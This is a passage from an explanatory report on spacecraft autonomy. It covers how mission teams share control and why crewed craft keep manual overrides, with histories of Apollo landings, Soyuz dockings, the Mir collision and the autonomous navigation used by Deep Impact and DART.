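A month without a dangerous failure would show only that the risk is below about 10% a day. The comparison with ground results would be much more informative, because it would measure the error in every position estimate and planned burn, including errors too small to cause trouble. Engineers could also introduce faults deliberately. If the software recovered from 60 faults that were representative of those it might encounter, they could be 95% confident that it would recover from at least 95% of such faults. But they can only introduce faults they have thought of, and the spacecraft losses described earlier mostly involved situations nobody had anticipated.

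The proposal is modest in other ways. The spacecraft would follow a route designed on Earth, make only simple decisions, and hand control back to people when something unexpected happened. The team judged that software for more complex decisions would not be ready within two or three years. It suggested that the spacecraft could later run more advanced planners in "shadow mode", where a planner makes decisions but the spacecraft does not act on them. Engineers could then check months of a planner's decisions before giving it any control. A flagship could do the same during a long cruise, if it had computing power to spare.

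Better evidence might not be enough to make onboard navigation standard. Deep Space 1 navigated by itself for three months, and missions still went back to ground navigation whenever they could. The navigation team thinks a new demonstration would have a better chance because antenna time is now scarce and missions face more pressure to cut operating costs. But the team did not estimate how much money or antenna time onboard navigation would save, so a manager would still have to take the benefit largely on trust.

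The team also wants NASA to offer extra funding to missions that adopt autonomous navigation, as Amini and colleagues had suggested for autonomy in general. In the invented competition above, the planner reduced the proposal's value by $5.5 million. A bonus worth more than that to the proposing team would make including the planner the better choice, unless reviewers marked the proposal down further for accepting the bonus.

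## How do mission teams share control of a spacecraft?

Extra funding might persuade a mission to carry an onboard planner, but its scientists and engineers would still have to work with the planner, and they already have to share the spacecraft. In an interview with Trevor Owens (2025), *How Organizations & Teams Shape Science*, the sociologist Janet Vertesi calls this "the bus problem": about 300 people are on a bus with one steering wheel and one camera, and they have to decide where to go and what to photograph. Every team has its own rules for making such decisions, and a planner would take over some of them.

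### Who watched the teams

Most of what outsiders know about these rules comes from three researchers who joined the Mars Exploration Rover mission, which landed two solar-powered rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004.

William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA, led a group that observed the science team and took part in its work from 2002 to 2005, according to New Books Network's page on his book *Working on Mars* (2012). Zara Mirmalek, a member of the mission, spent a year at JPL for *Making Time on Mars*. Vertesi spent two years with the team, from 2006 to 2008, according to the same site's page on her *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015). Her *Shaping Science* (2020) draws on a decade of fieldwork to compare the rover team with one that explored Saturn. She gave the missions pseudonyms, but the Saturn mission can only be Cassini, which orbited the planet from 2004 to 2017.

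Clancey and Mirmalek observed the hectic first months. For 90 days, staff kept Martian hours so that they could plan while the rovers slept. Because a Martian day is longer than an Earth day, a shift that began at nine in the morning began at nine in the evening 18 days later. The rovers were on nearly opposite sides of the planet, so there were two Martian time zones. Mirmalek found that this led to breakdowns in technology and communication, informal workarounds and extra work, according to the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard (2020). By the time Vertesi arrived, most scientists had gone home and joined the meetings remotely.

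All three researchers had access that few outsiders get, but they were close to the people they studied. They later joined mission staff in signing a white paper, *Sociological Considerations for the Success of Planetary Exploration Missions* (Vertesi, Pappalardo and colleagues), which urged NASA to fund more research like theirs.

### One plan that everybody accepts

Clancey (2009), in *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)*, describes how Opportunity's 37 scientists planned a sol. They sat in four groups organised by scientific theme and a fifth for long-term planning. A working group asked each theme group what it wanted and settled on one list of activities, which engineers turned into commands. Anyone who wanted a special observation had to give a scientific reason, preferably a hypothesis to test. On sol 25, the chair warned the scientists not to grind into rocks just to see what was there.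 The scientists were discussing whether observations were worth making, and the commands went through safety checks later.

The planning meeting ended with a poll on whether everyone was "happy" with the plan. Massimo Mazzotti of the University of California, Berkeley, writes in a review of *Seeing Like a Rover* that the rover did not move until every team member had said yes, and that the team had a set procedure for dealing with anyone who was not happy.

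In *Q&A with Janet Vertesi, Author of Shaping Science*, Vertesi told Shiv Issar (2021) that the mission's lead scientist refused to let the team vote because he did not want to create factions. A 20-to-17 vote would have produced a plan, but 17 people would have had a reason to reopen the question the next day. Scientists who instead said they were happy with a plan had committed themselves to it.

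### Which way round Home Plate?

Team members sometimes accepted plans they disliked. As winter approached, Spirit's team had to decide which way to drive around Home Plate, a small rock formation. The rover was losing power as the sunlight weakened, and it might have driven into shadow and been unable to get out. James Rice, a geologist, argued for going counterclockwise. He told Clancey that the discussion was probably the most wrenching of the whole mission at Spirit's site. The team chose the clockwise route, mainly for safety, and Rice conceded that he couldn't really argue with that. Nathalie Cabrol, another scientist, was frustrated at leaving the most interesting rocks in the area, but she said the rover would die if it did not reach a safe place.

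A planner with a good enough map could have predicted the battery charge on each route. To choose between them, it would also have needed a value for the rover's future work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the counterclockwise route yields 20 units of science before winter instead of 10, but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of losing the rover. If a surviving rover would go on to produce 100 units, the added risk loses 5 units on average, which is less than the 10 gained, so the counterclockwise route is better. If it would produce 400, the average loss is 20 units, and the clockwise route is better. The team chose a route without having to agree on such a number, and those who had argued for the other route heard the reasons.

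Clancey reports this debate from later interviews with two people unhappy with the result. Nobody can say whether the other route would have trapped Spirit.

Some compromises would have been much easier to automate. On Spirit's long drive to the Columbia Hills, the scientists worried that the rover would fail before it had collected much data, so the team compromised by planning to repeat a set of key measurements every fourth sol. The scientist David Des Marais named this routine "the sol quartet". Software could have followed the rule, but only after the team had agreed on it.

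### Imagining the rover's body

The scientists planned partly by imagining themselves on Mars. Des Marais said they began with engineering diagrams of what the rover could reach and used them less as they gained a sense of its body. Cabrol noticed people turning their heads when they asked for a picture of what was "behind us". Vertesi saw team members use their feet and arms to work out how the rover could dig a trench with its wheels. She came to feel Spirit's stuck wheel and Opportunity's stiff shoulder joint as stiffness in her own body, as The Space Review's *Seeing Like A Rover* recounts.

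This habit gave geologists and engineers a shared way to discuss a movement before anyone wrote a command. It may also have helped them notice plans that the rover could not carry out, although none of the researchers measured that. If software planned most of the movements, operators would get less practice at this skill, which they would need most when the software failed.

### Dividing up time at Saturn

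Cassini's scientists shared their spacecraft by dividing it up. NASA chose the instruments in 1989 for a design with a movable platform and turntables that would let them point in different directions. During a funding crisis in 1992, it cut the platform and turntables and fixed the instruments to the body of the spacecraft, so a team that turned Cassini to aim its own instrument also turned everyone else's. Vertesi and colleagues report that Cassini staff said this mismatch between independent teams and shared hardware made planning slower and more expensive.

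Data storage was limited too. When the recorder was full, Cassini had to stop observing and turn towards Earth, and sending the data could take nine hours, according to SpaceNews' *As if going to Saturn wasn’t hard enough*.

Steadman and Ray (2011), who planned observations for Cassini, describe how instrument teams divided up a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan. Each team requested time around the closest approach. The scientists negotiated a draft timeline and then added "riders", observations that one instrument could make while another controlled where the spacecraft pointed. Planners then worked out the power and data settings. The Titan group had to do this for 126 flybys (Pitesky, Burton and colleagues, 2010, *Cassini Titan Science Integration*).

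Vertesi watched these scientists colour in spreadsheet cells to show who agreed to what. They called the process "integration" and rarely mentioned consensus, which many of them distrusted because it flattened differences of opinion. They wanted a fair result, though each subgroup had its own idea of fairness. Early in the mission, one of its leaders had brought in an economist to help design the trading system.

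According to Vertesi, the two ways of sharing produced different science. Cassini's teams learned a lot about the dark and bright "spokes" in Saturn's rings and about the rings' temperature, but to her knowledge hardly anyone asked whether one affected the other. The observations needed to answer such a question were hard to coordinate. On Mars, scientists usually chose targets that several instruments could study together, but got less depth and coverage from each one.

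It is hard to tell how much of this difference came from organisation, because one team had rovers, the other had an orbiter with fixed instruments, and they studied very different worlds. Vertesi answers that NASA has since flown orbiters organised like her Mars team and rovers organised more like her Saturn team, and that her findings still hold, though she did not name those missions in the interview. The loss of Cassini's platform suggests that hardware also mattered.

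### Whose priorities does the software follow?

Mission teams have to set an onboard planner's priorities before they know what will go wrong. Suppose two instrument teams each have one observation a day, and on one day in five the planner has to drop one of the two observations. If the same team always ranks lower, it loses 20% of its observations and the other loses none. If the teams met regularly to decide, they would probably take turns, and each would lose 10%.

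Programmers could make the planner keep a tally and take turns too, but the team would have to decide whether to count observations, hours or data, and each choice favours somebody. Cassini's subgroups could reach a deal without agreeing on a definition of fairness, but programmers would have to give the planner one. Participants in the Triton planning trial still argued over such trade-offs even when they could see the odds.

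Written priorities could also be fairer than a meeting. Vertesi told Issar that friendship networks among planetary scientists formed a hierarchy, and that teams ostracised certain women while working well with others. A ranking that everyone can read gives an outsider something specific to challenge, but it helps only if the outsider also has a say in writing it.

### Credit and blame

On the rover mission, no scientist could claim individual credit for a discovery. Clancey thinks people tolerated this because everyone gave up credit equally and because they identified with the rover. Their daily reports described what Spirit had done without mentioning the scientists. Clancey objects to such language in *Working on Mars*, arguing that the scientists were the explorers and the rovers their tools. In one of his *Essays*, he asks what people would call a machine that could really decide which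 rocks to pick up. AEGIS now makes a limited version of that choice, but scientists specify what kind of rock it should select.

Cassini's teams had more to lose from onboard autonomy. Vertesi and colleagues defend the right of such teams to temporarily keep data to themselves, because the teams worked hard to win the observing time. A team could hardly make that argument about an observation that software had added on its own.

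An onboard planner would also change who is blamed for a failure. The rover team spoke of "the sniper", a failure that could end the mission at any moment. Steve Squyres, the lead scientist, told Earth Magazine in *Down to Earth With* that how people feel about the end of a mission depends very much on how it ends, and his first example was a mistake by the team. If everyone had agreed to a drive that destroyed the rover, everyone would share the blame. With a planner, the last human decision might be a battery limit that one engineer had set weeks before, so that engineer would have good reason to set it cautiously.

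### When scientists stop approving each observation

If scientists approved only a rover's goals, they would have fewer chances to explain their hypotheses to one another or to notice that two instruments could work on the same rock. The data would also be harder to interpret. If 90 of the 100 rocks a rover studied were pale, pale rocks might be common there, or the software might be biased toward selecting them. To tell which, scientists would need a record of the rocks the rover had passed over.

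Scientists on other missions never had this daily say. Clancey points out that Hubble's observers submit proposals months in advance. Cassini's teams negotiated each flyby long before it happened. An onboard planner would make these scientists less certain that an agreed observation would take place.

### Does culture hold autonomy back?

Carl Sagan's study group blamed NASA's conservatism for its slow progress with machine intelligence. The fieldwork suggests that scientists might also resist autonomy because they care deeply about exploring Mars and want to choose the next rock themselves. Cabrol, a rover scientist, came in hours before her shift to be among the first to see new pictures. Aileen Yingst, another rover scientist, compared her work to a religious calling.

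But while Vertesi was observing the rover team, the mission approved targeting software and turned down a scheduler. If scientists had been protecting their right to choose rocks, they would have objected more to the targeting software. Concern about risk explains the decisions better, because the targeting software affected much less of the rover's day than the scheduler would have.

Vertesi also argues that a team's habits form when the mission begins and are hard to change later. The Perseverance team did change its planning method more than two years after landing, with a lot of training. This may not contradict her, because the new method left scientists in charge of what the rover studied.

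Defenders of these practices say they keep rival groups working together and catch mistakes. Vertesi and colleagues describe strong loyalty among the rover staff. Some of the evidence for harmony comes from the team's own opinion of itself. According to a grant summary on Grantome, members called their mission uniquely harmonious and saw others as fragmented. Cassini's rival teams also cooperated for years without much interest in consensus, so seeking consensus is not the only way to keep a team together.

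There is less evidence on whether these meetings prevent mistakes. At Home Plate, the discussion revealed a danger to the rover, and the team avoided it. But nobody counted how many errors teams caught or missed in such meetings, and Mazzotti notes that Vertesi chose to study routine work rather than breakdowns. A meeting of scientists would not have spotted the wrong memory addresses that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. Asking everyone to be happy with a plan might even discourage the one person with doubts from speaking up.

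Sharing control this way also takes many people. According to NASA (2013), the designers of Cassini's last extended mission expected to lose 40% of the staff, which would limit how often they could schedule key events and how complex the observations could be. An automated planner that handled some of the details might have let a smaller team attempt more.

Both missions that Vertesi compared were successful and lasted for years, so the comparison cannot show whether teams on failed missions worked differently. Both were NASA missions, and neither had an onboard planner running its daily schedule. A better test would be for an independent researcher to watch one team before and after it adopted a planner. Perseverance offered that opportunity when its team adopted one, but the accounts of the change come from insiders.

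## Why have astronauts kept manual controls?

A software error on a robotic mission can mean losing observations or the spacecraft, but on a crewed mission it can kill the astronauts. Since the first crewed flights in 1961, astronauts have argued with engineers over how much of a spacecraft the crew should be able to control. Computers now do most of the flying, but NASA still requires controls that let the crew take over.

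### The lock on Vostok's controls

Vostok, the Soviet capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961, could fly its whole mission automatically. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, counts 4 switches and 35 indicators on its panel. Mercury, the first American capsule, had 56 switches and 76 indicators. In an emergency, the only things a Vostok cosmonaut could do by hand were turn the capsule and fire the engine that would bring it down.

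The designers also locked the manual steering, because they feared that spaceflight might affect Gagarin's mind. They debated whether to radio him the combination in an emergency, and decided to put it on board in a sealed envelope. To save him the time of opening it, an engineer whispered the code, 1-2-5, to him before launch, but Gagarin replied that his instructor had already told him, according to The Moscow Times (2011).

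Soviet engineers often attributed Vostok's automation to their powerful rockets, which could lift heavy backup equipment. Gerovitch gives more weight to the military's role. To win approval for a crewed spacecraft, Vostok's designers had promised that it could also fly without a crew as a reconnaissance satellite. They built the automatic controls first and added manual ones later, partly to reassure the cosmonaut that he could save himself.

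In March 1965, the two cosmonauts aboard Voskhod 2 had to point their spacecraft by hand for its return. The automatic system had shut down the steering engines because an error in its mathematical model made working engines appear faulty. The designers had moved the manual controls to the side of the cabin to make room for other equipment, so Pavel Beliaev had to lie across both seats to reach them while Alexei Leonov held him in place. They returned to their seats before firing the engine, and the delay made them overshoot their landing site and spend two nights in a snowy forest.

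### What the computer did while Armstrong steered

The Apollo lunar lander's computer could also land automatically. Ragsdale (2019), in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, describes how one program slowed the lander from about 1,700 metres per second to 137, and another flew it to a point 30 metres above the landing site. For the final descent, the commander could choose between three programs:

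- P65 landed the craft automatically.
- P66 let the commander steer while the computer controlled the throttle.
- P67 gave the commander both jobs. NASA dropped this option before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that it was too much work.

On 20 July 1969, Apollo 11's lander was about six kilometres off course. Before the descent, its thrusters had slightly changed its speed while the program that measured such changes was not running. The computer was guiding it towards a crater 190 metres wide, surrounded by boulders the size of cars. At an altitude of about 210 metres, Neil Armstrong took over the steering and tilted the lander to fly across the crater. At about 120 metres, he started the program P66.

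Armstrong's joystick controlled the thrusters through the computer. When he moved it, he set a rate of rotation, and the computer fired the thrusters to produce that rate. When he let go, the computer held the lander at its new angle. Each click of a separate switch changed the target speed of descent by 0.3 metres per second, and the computer adjusted the main engine to match, using its own estimates of speed and altitude.

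This saved Armstrong a difficult calculation. The engine had to hold up the lander's weight and also push it sideways whenever he tilted it. At a tilt of angle θ, a steady descent requires a thrust of

*T* = *mg* / cos θ

where *m* is the lander's mass and *g* is lunar gravity. A tilt of 20 degrees needs about 6% more thrust than flying upright, and changes the horizontal speed by about 0.6 metres per second every second. Without the automatic throttle, Armstrong would have had to correct the thrust each time he tilted the lander, while its mass kept falling as it burned fuel.

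Ragsdale thinks Apollo 11 would probably have crashed under P65. But during the approach, Armstrong could instead have used the joystick to move the computer's landing target and let the computer keep flying. The landing therefore shows that somebody had to see the boulders, but it is weaker evidence that a person had to steer around them.

Eyles's *LGC Astronaut Interfaces During Landing* documents that later landing software included an automatic mode within P66, but the commanders of all six landings steered by hand. In *Digital Apollo*, the historian David Mindell connects this preference to test pilots' professional identity, since they saw themselves as more than passengers. He also argues that the word "manual" is misleading because every steering command in these landings went through a computer.

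### The Shuttle's unused landing system

The Space Shuttle could land automatically too, but no crew let it do so in 135 flights. NASA had planned to leave the first Shuttle on automatic control until it slowed below the speed of sound. At about 20 times that speed, the Shuttle began to oscillate from side to side, and the commander, John Young, took over to stop it. He later landed it by hand.

On the Shuttle's third flight, the automatic system brought it down to about 38 metres above the ground before the commander took over. The handover led to a severe oscillation because the commander's corrections kept making the motion worse. A pilot who takes over that late has only seconds to learn how the vehicle responds. The incident is evidence against late handovers, but not against automatic landing, because the system did not complete the landing.

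The Soviet shuttle, Buran, landed itself without a crew on its only spaceflight, in 1988. This showed that automatic landing was feasible, though one landing is little evidence of reliability. On later American shuttle flights, pilots took over well before reaching the runway, which gave them time to get used to the controls but left the automatic touchdown untested.

### Automatic docking and its failures

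Docking gives a better comparison because Soviet and Russian crews have used both manual and automatic control. Gerovitch describes the first four cases below, and a NASA history of the Mir space station records the fifth.

| Flight | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 3, 1968 | The cosmonaut misread the other craft's indicators while steering by hand | No docking |
| Soyuz 8, 1969 | The automatic approach failed, and the craft drifted from 1,000 to 3,000 metres apart while the crew waited for permission to steer | No docking |
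| Soyuz 15, 1974 | The automatic system misjudged the distance and accelerated towards the station | A near collision, then another dangerous flyby |
| Soyuz 25, 1977 | The crew, steering by hand, did not recognise the docking port from an unfamiliar angle | No docking |
| Soyuz TM-20, 1994 | The craft began to turn sideways during its automatic approach | The crew docked by hand |

Training helped, but only for situations that the simulator reproduced. After Soyuz 3, Vladimir Shatalov practised 800 simulated dockings before docking Soyuz 4 by hand. The Soyuz 25 crew had also practised intensively, but never from the angle at which they approached the station. They thought they were looking at its underside and turned away from the port.

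After that failure, Soviet planners made automatic docking the normal method and let cosmonauts take over only if it failed. This limited the harm from human error, but it left crews watching a system that usually worked. Soyuz 15's crew had already been in that position, and Gerovitch thinks they were not ready to take over quickly because the designers had made them passive observers.

### The collision with Mir

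By the 1990s, Russia's automatic docking system, Kurs, had become expensive. A Ukrainian company made it, and each Progress supply ship burned up after its mission with a set on board. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* reports that Russia turned to an existing manual system, TORU, because it could no longer afford Kurs. With TORU, a cosmonaut on Mir steered the approaching ship by radio while watching pictures from its camera.

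In March 1997 the commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, lost the picture during a TORU test, and the Progress cargo ship narrowly missed Mir. *Collision in Space*, an analysis of the human factors, reports that controllers suspected the Kurs radar had interfered with the camera, so they switched the radar off for the next test. This made the test harder, because Tsibliyev had no measurements of distance or speed when he took control of another Progress, about six kilometres away, on 25 June.

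The ship was approaching at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. Tsibliyev had to judge its speed from how quickly Mir grew on his screen. At two kilometres, Mir's image would grow by 2.6% in ten seconds at the planned speed and by 3.4% at the actual one. He had to notice this difference in a poor picture, with clouds moving in the background. With the same braking force, the ship also needed 69% more distance to stop at the higher speed.

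Tsibliyev realised that the ship was approaching too fast when it was about 250 metres away. It hit one of Mir's modules at about three metres per second and punctured the hull. The crew had roughly 28 minutes before they would have to leave the station, and they sealed off the module in about 11. In later simulations, the ship often missed Mir when Tsibliyev steered differently, or even when he didn't steer at all.

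Tsibliyev had last practised on a simulator four months earlier. He had taken only two days off in that time, and the crew's pay depended on completing planned tasks. The Russian inquiry still found him and his flight engineer at fault "beyond any doubt", the Los Angeles Times reported. *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR* (1997) says that RSC Energia, which ran Mir, also considered crew errors the main factors. Tsibliyev blamed failing equipment and a lack of money, The Independent reported.

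In simulations after the crash, other cosmonauts also missed the port or hit the station. A Russian specialist said that the only one who docked had partly ignored the instructions. Some of these simulations made the ship harder to control than it had been in June, so they don't clear Tsibliyev completely, but they suggest that the June test was too difficult.

### Dragon, Starliner and Orion

SpaceX's Crew Dragon routinely docks with the International Space Station by itself. On its first crewed flight, in May 2020, Doug Hurley briefly steered it using a touchscreen, then let the software complete the docking. The station's position is well known, its docking port is built for the purpose, and the spacecraft can stop or back away if something looks wrong. A spacecraft approaching an uncooperative satellite or an unmapped lunar crater has fewer of these advantages.

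Boeing's Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. Its clock was off by 11 hours because the software had read the time from the rocket too early. The capsule missed the engine burn that would have put it on course for the space station, and wasted fuel on small corrections. Radio problems delayed commands from Earth, and Boeing had to give up the docking.

Astronauts aboard Starliner might have noticed the missed burn and fired the engine themselves. They would have been much less likely to find a second software error, which could have made the discarded service module strike the capsule before re-entry. Engineers on Earth found and fixed that error while the spacecraft was still in orbit.

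Five small thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station on its crewed test flight in June 2024. Astronaut Butch Wilmore took manual control and kept the capsule steady while controllers on Earth got four of them working again. The automatic system then finished the docking. NASA later decided not to risk bringing the crew home in the capsule, and it returned empty under automatic control.

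The Artemis II astronauts flew by hand in April 2026 mainly as a test. About three hours after launch, they steered their Orion capsule towards and away from the rocket's detached upper stage. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that the exercise lasted about 70 minutes and that Orion then backed away automatically. Victor Glover, the pilot, used one hand controller to turn the capsule and another to move it in a straight line. On 4 April, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen tried two thruster modes in a 41-minute test, according to Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026).

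The two manual piloting tests took up less than 1% of Orion's flight, and software handled the large engine burns. NASA wanted to know how the capsule responded to a pilot because later crews will have to dock with lunar landers, and simulators on Earth can't fully reproduce the real craft.

### What NASA's rules require

Human-rating is the process of showing that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. NASA's standard for it, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (2023), requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, including mode changes and automatic aborts, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe.

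The crew must also be able to control the spacecraft's direction and flight path. The pilot must be able to bypass the automatic guidance, not just choose from a menu of routes selected by the computer, although the pilot's commands may still go through the flight control system. Armstrong's landing would meet this definition. When nothing has failed, the craft must score between 1 and 3 on the ten-point scale that test pilots use to rate handling, where 1 is best.

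The standard makes an exception for roughly the first 30 km of a launch, when a small change of direction could break the rocket apart. If the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, the spacecraft must start an abort by itself, because people might react too slowly. The crew and ground controllers must be able to start one too.

An uncrewed craft manoeuvring near a crewed one must obey at least three commands from the crew: stop, continue and move away. DART, which could not receive commands when it hit its target in 2005, would have failed this requirement.

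Spacecraft with manual controls still need automation. In its software guidance, NASA also wants the functions that keep a crew alive to work without help from the ground or the crew, in case the astronauts are unconscious or absent. A NASA presentation on the history of the rules lists manual control among the few requirements that always cause the most trouble. Designers have to pay for it, test it and prevent the crew from using it by accident.

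### Safety or status?

Some decisions about manual control were clearly also about jobs. Gagarin argued in 1961 that only pilots could fly in space. When the Soviet Union prepared to land on the Moon, its chief designer, Vasily Mishin, reduced the pilot's role in favour of automation. Gerovitch suggests that Mishin may have done this partly to help engineers from his own design bureau compete with military pilots for the seat, since simpler controls required less training.

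Crews wanted manual controls for safety as well as prestige. In *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut*, Gerovitch recounts that early cosmonauts asked for a manual release for their backup parachutes, but the designers refused. In 1967, Vladimir Komarov steered Soyuz 1 into position for its return by hand after the automatic system failed. The parachute system then failed too. He had no manual way to override it, and he died when the capsule hit the ground, though a manual release might not have saved him.

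NASA's exceptions suggest that safety now matters more than pilots' status. If the rules existed mainly to protect that status, they would hardly deny pilots control during launch or require automatic aborts. The Shuttle case is less clear, because pilots had good reason to avoid a late handover but could also have avoided one by letting the system finish the landing.

### What the accident record can decide

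Crews usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so comparing their failure rate with the software's makes them look worse than they are. Suppose an automatic system attempts 1,000 dockings and fails in 20. Crews take over in those 20 cases and save 18. The crews' failure rate is 10% and the software's is 2%, but without the crews there would have been 20 failures instead of two. If crews had steered all 1,000 dockings and failed in 3%, there would have been 30 failures. In this invented example, automatic docking with a trained crew in reserve is safer than either method alone, provided crews seldom take over without need.

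The real record is too small to provide such numbers. Six successful Apollo landings are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence, and nobody tried an automatic landing for comparison.

Accident reports are also unreliable about who was at fault. After Voskhod 2, investigators first criticised the cabin design and the crew's breach of the rules, then dropped both criticisms in a bargain between the two sides. After Soyuz 15, officials blamed the crew for an obvious failure of the automatic system, because NASA was worried about Soyuz's reliability and the craft was due to dock with an American Apollo the next year. Counts of human error based on these reports therefore partly reflect negotiations.

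Engineers could compare crews and software more fairly in simulators by giving both the same faults at random. But Soyuz 3's manual controls differed from the simulator's, and Soyuz 25's crew had learned to recognise the station from the wrong angle. They would first have to check the simulator against real flights, including some in which astronauts steered when they didn't need to, as they did on Artemis II.

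## When does distance force a mission to delegate?

Astronauts can take over from a computer because they are on board. With a robotic spacecraft, the people who could intervene are on Earth, and some events are over before a signal could travel to Earth and back.

Amini and colleagues state the rule as a comparison between the time the control loop takes and the time in which the spacecraft needs a new response. If *W* is the wait for radio contact, *L* the light time, *P* the time people spend planning and *T* the time available to respond, people on Earth are too slow when

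*W* + 2*L* + *P* > *T*

The Perseverance rover entered the Martian atmosphere on 18 February 2021 and landed about seven minutes later. At the time, a signal took 11.4 minutes to reach Earth, so even with constant contact and instant decisions, a signal and its reply would have taken nearly 23 minutes. News that the descent had started reached Earth more than four minutes after the rover had landed, and an immediate reply would have arrived about 16 minutes after the landing. When Mars is at its minimum distance from Earth, about 55 million km, the round trip still takes just over six minutes, so a reply would arrive when the descent was almost over.

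A slow loop between Earth and the spacecraft does not matter if people can predict what will happen and write a timetable. They can often do this for an engine burn in open space, where gravity is well known, but not for a landing, because winds and air density vary. Perseverance's software therefore compared pictures of the ground with a stored map, which people had made and marked with hazards, and picked a safe place to land.

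The same comparison gives different answers for other events:

| Event | Time available | Signal's round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Perseverance's descent to Mars, 2021 | 7 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Deep Impact, from its last course correction to hitting a comet, 2005 | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| DART, from first detecting its target asteroid to hitting it, 2022 | 73 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| One flight by Dragonfly on Saturn's moon Titan, planned for the 2030s | Up to about half an hour | More than 2 hours |

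### Deep Impact

On 4 July 2005, NASA's Deep Impact mission crashed a 364 kg probe into Tempel 1 at about 10 km per second to expose the material under the comet's surface. A second spacecraft watched from a distance. The comet's solid core was about 7 km across, and nobody could determine its exact size, shape and orbit in advance.

People on Earth steered Deep Impact's two joined spacecraft until the day before impact. Preparing a course correction took far longer than the signal took to reach them. Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek report in *Deep Impact Comet Encounter* that navigators had to stop collecting tracking data 11 hours before their last course correction. For the final two hours, the probe steered itself with AutoNav, the navigation software that Deep Space 1 had tested. AutoNav used a new picture every 15 seconds, recalculated the probe's course every minute, and worked out three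 engine burns.

*Autonomous Navigation for the Deep Impact Mission Encounter with Comet Tempel 1* (Mastrodemos, Kubitschek and Synnott) calls this "scripted autonomy". Engineers had fixed the number and timing of the burns, how often to take pictures, and how bright a pixel had to be to count as part of the comet's core instead of the surrounding dust. AutoNav chose the size and direction of each burn and where to hit, favouring a sunlit spot that the other spacecraft could see.

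The spacecraft that was meant to survive also ran AutoNav, but with less authority. It could point its cameras and adjust the timing of its pictures, but it did not use the part of the program that calculates burns.

Simulations had shaped the rules for choosing an impact point. When the probe aimed at the centre of the bright area, it missed an awkward two-lobed comet in 2.75% of about 9,000 runs. With the final rules, it missed in at most 0.05% of about 100,000 runs. The flight team also ran 346 tests of the second spacecraft's part in the encounter, and these tests took more than 6,000 hours. During the cruise, the team tested AutoNav by having it track Saturn and pick an imaginary impact point there. They could not test the probe steering by itself, because it rode on the other spacecraft until 24 hours before impact. After the probe's first burn worked, the team's confidence "just went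 sky high", the deputy project manager said in *Bullseye*, a Space.com article.

The probe hit the comet, and it needed the software to do so. NASA reconstructed its path and found that the probe would have missed if it had made no burns or only the first one.

AutoNav's control over the timing of the pictures turned out to matter much less. When engineers wrote the commands, the predicted impact time was uncertain by three minutes, and the rapid pictures had to start within about three seconds of the right time. But by the day of the encounter, navigators on Earth knew the comet's path so well that AutoNav changed the timing by only about a second. A picture timetable based on the navigators' latest estimate would probably have been good enough.

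The tests also missed an excessive pointing error that the larger spacecraft registered as the two separated. The team had switched off the automatic responses during separation, so the false alarm did no harm.

### DART at Dimorphos

NASA's second DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, was sent to hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits the larger Didymos, and change its orbit. Rehm's *SMART Nav*, an article from the laboratory that built DART, explains that a 1.5-minute round trip for radio signals was too slow for a spacecraft covering about 370 km a minute.

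For DART, the time people would have needed to analyse each picture and plan a burn was a larger problem than the signal delay. Signals could have made 48 round trips in the 73 minutes after the spacecraft first detected Dimorphos. Before the handover to the onboard software, SMART Nav, navigators had worked with pictures taken every five hours. SMART Nav repeated its calculations about once a second.

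DART's SMART Nav software took control four hours and five minutes before impact on 26 September 2022. In each cycle it found the patches of light in a picture, calculated their centres and, once two asteroids were visible, selected the smaller. It then predicted how far DART would miss by and decided whether a burn was worth the fuel. People had already chosen the asteroid, and they had aimed DART so well that it did not need to change course until the software had locked on to Dimorphos. SMART Nav began steering towards it 50 minutes before impact, and the team could take back control until 30 minutes before impact. The software stopped steering two and a half minutes before impact so that the shaking of the long solar panels would not blur the last pictures.

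Nobody knew what Dimorphos looked like, so engineers simulated asteroids shaped like potatoes, dog bones and a rubber duck. They ran between 10,000 and 20,000 simulated approaches before launch. Early versions of the software often missed. In one kind of failure, a shadow made Didymos look like two objects, and the software picked the wrong one.

During the flight, the team tested SMART Nav on pictures of the moon Europa emerging from behind Jupiter, much as Dimorphos would appear from behind Didymos. After each flight test, the team corrected the simulation and ran more random trials (Chen, Jensenius and colleagues, 2023, *SMART Nav*). DART struck within 25 metres of the centre of Dimorphos, which is about 151 metres across (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023, *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence*).

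ESA launched the Hera spacecraft in October 2024 to examine the result of DART's impact, and now plans for it to arrive in late 2026. Hera has to stay near the asteroids for months, so a ground team has time to navigate it. ESA designed the main mission around ground navigation and kept that plan after DART succeeded at the same asteroids. It plans to try more autonomous navigation after Hera has met its main objectives.

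### Parker Solar Probe

Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in August 2018, flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere behind a heat shield. If it tilts too far, sunlight strikes parts that cannot withstand the heat. Its solar panels have to stick out far enough to produce power, but not so far that they overheat. Its software therefore continuously controls the spacecraft's direction, the angle of the panels and the cooling system.

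A signal from near the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, but often it cannot get through. Vaquero, Goodson and colleagues (2023) report in *On Track to Touch the Sun* that keeping the shield towards the Sun can block the radio link for several weeks on some orbits. The spacecraft has to protect itself throughout.

People on Earth still design and check every course correction, and they schedule none within about 67 million km of the Sun. They also decided in advance how the spacecraft should respond to faults. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) lists nine critical faults, each assigned to one of three safe modes. Seven threaten power or temperature. The other two are a processor that keeps restarting and a long period without commands from Earth.

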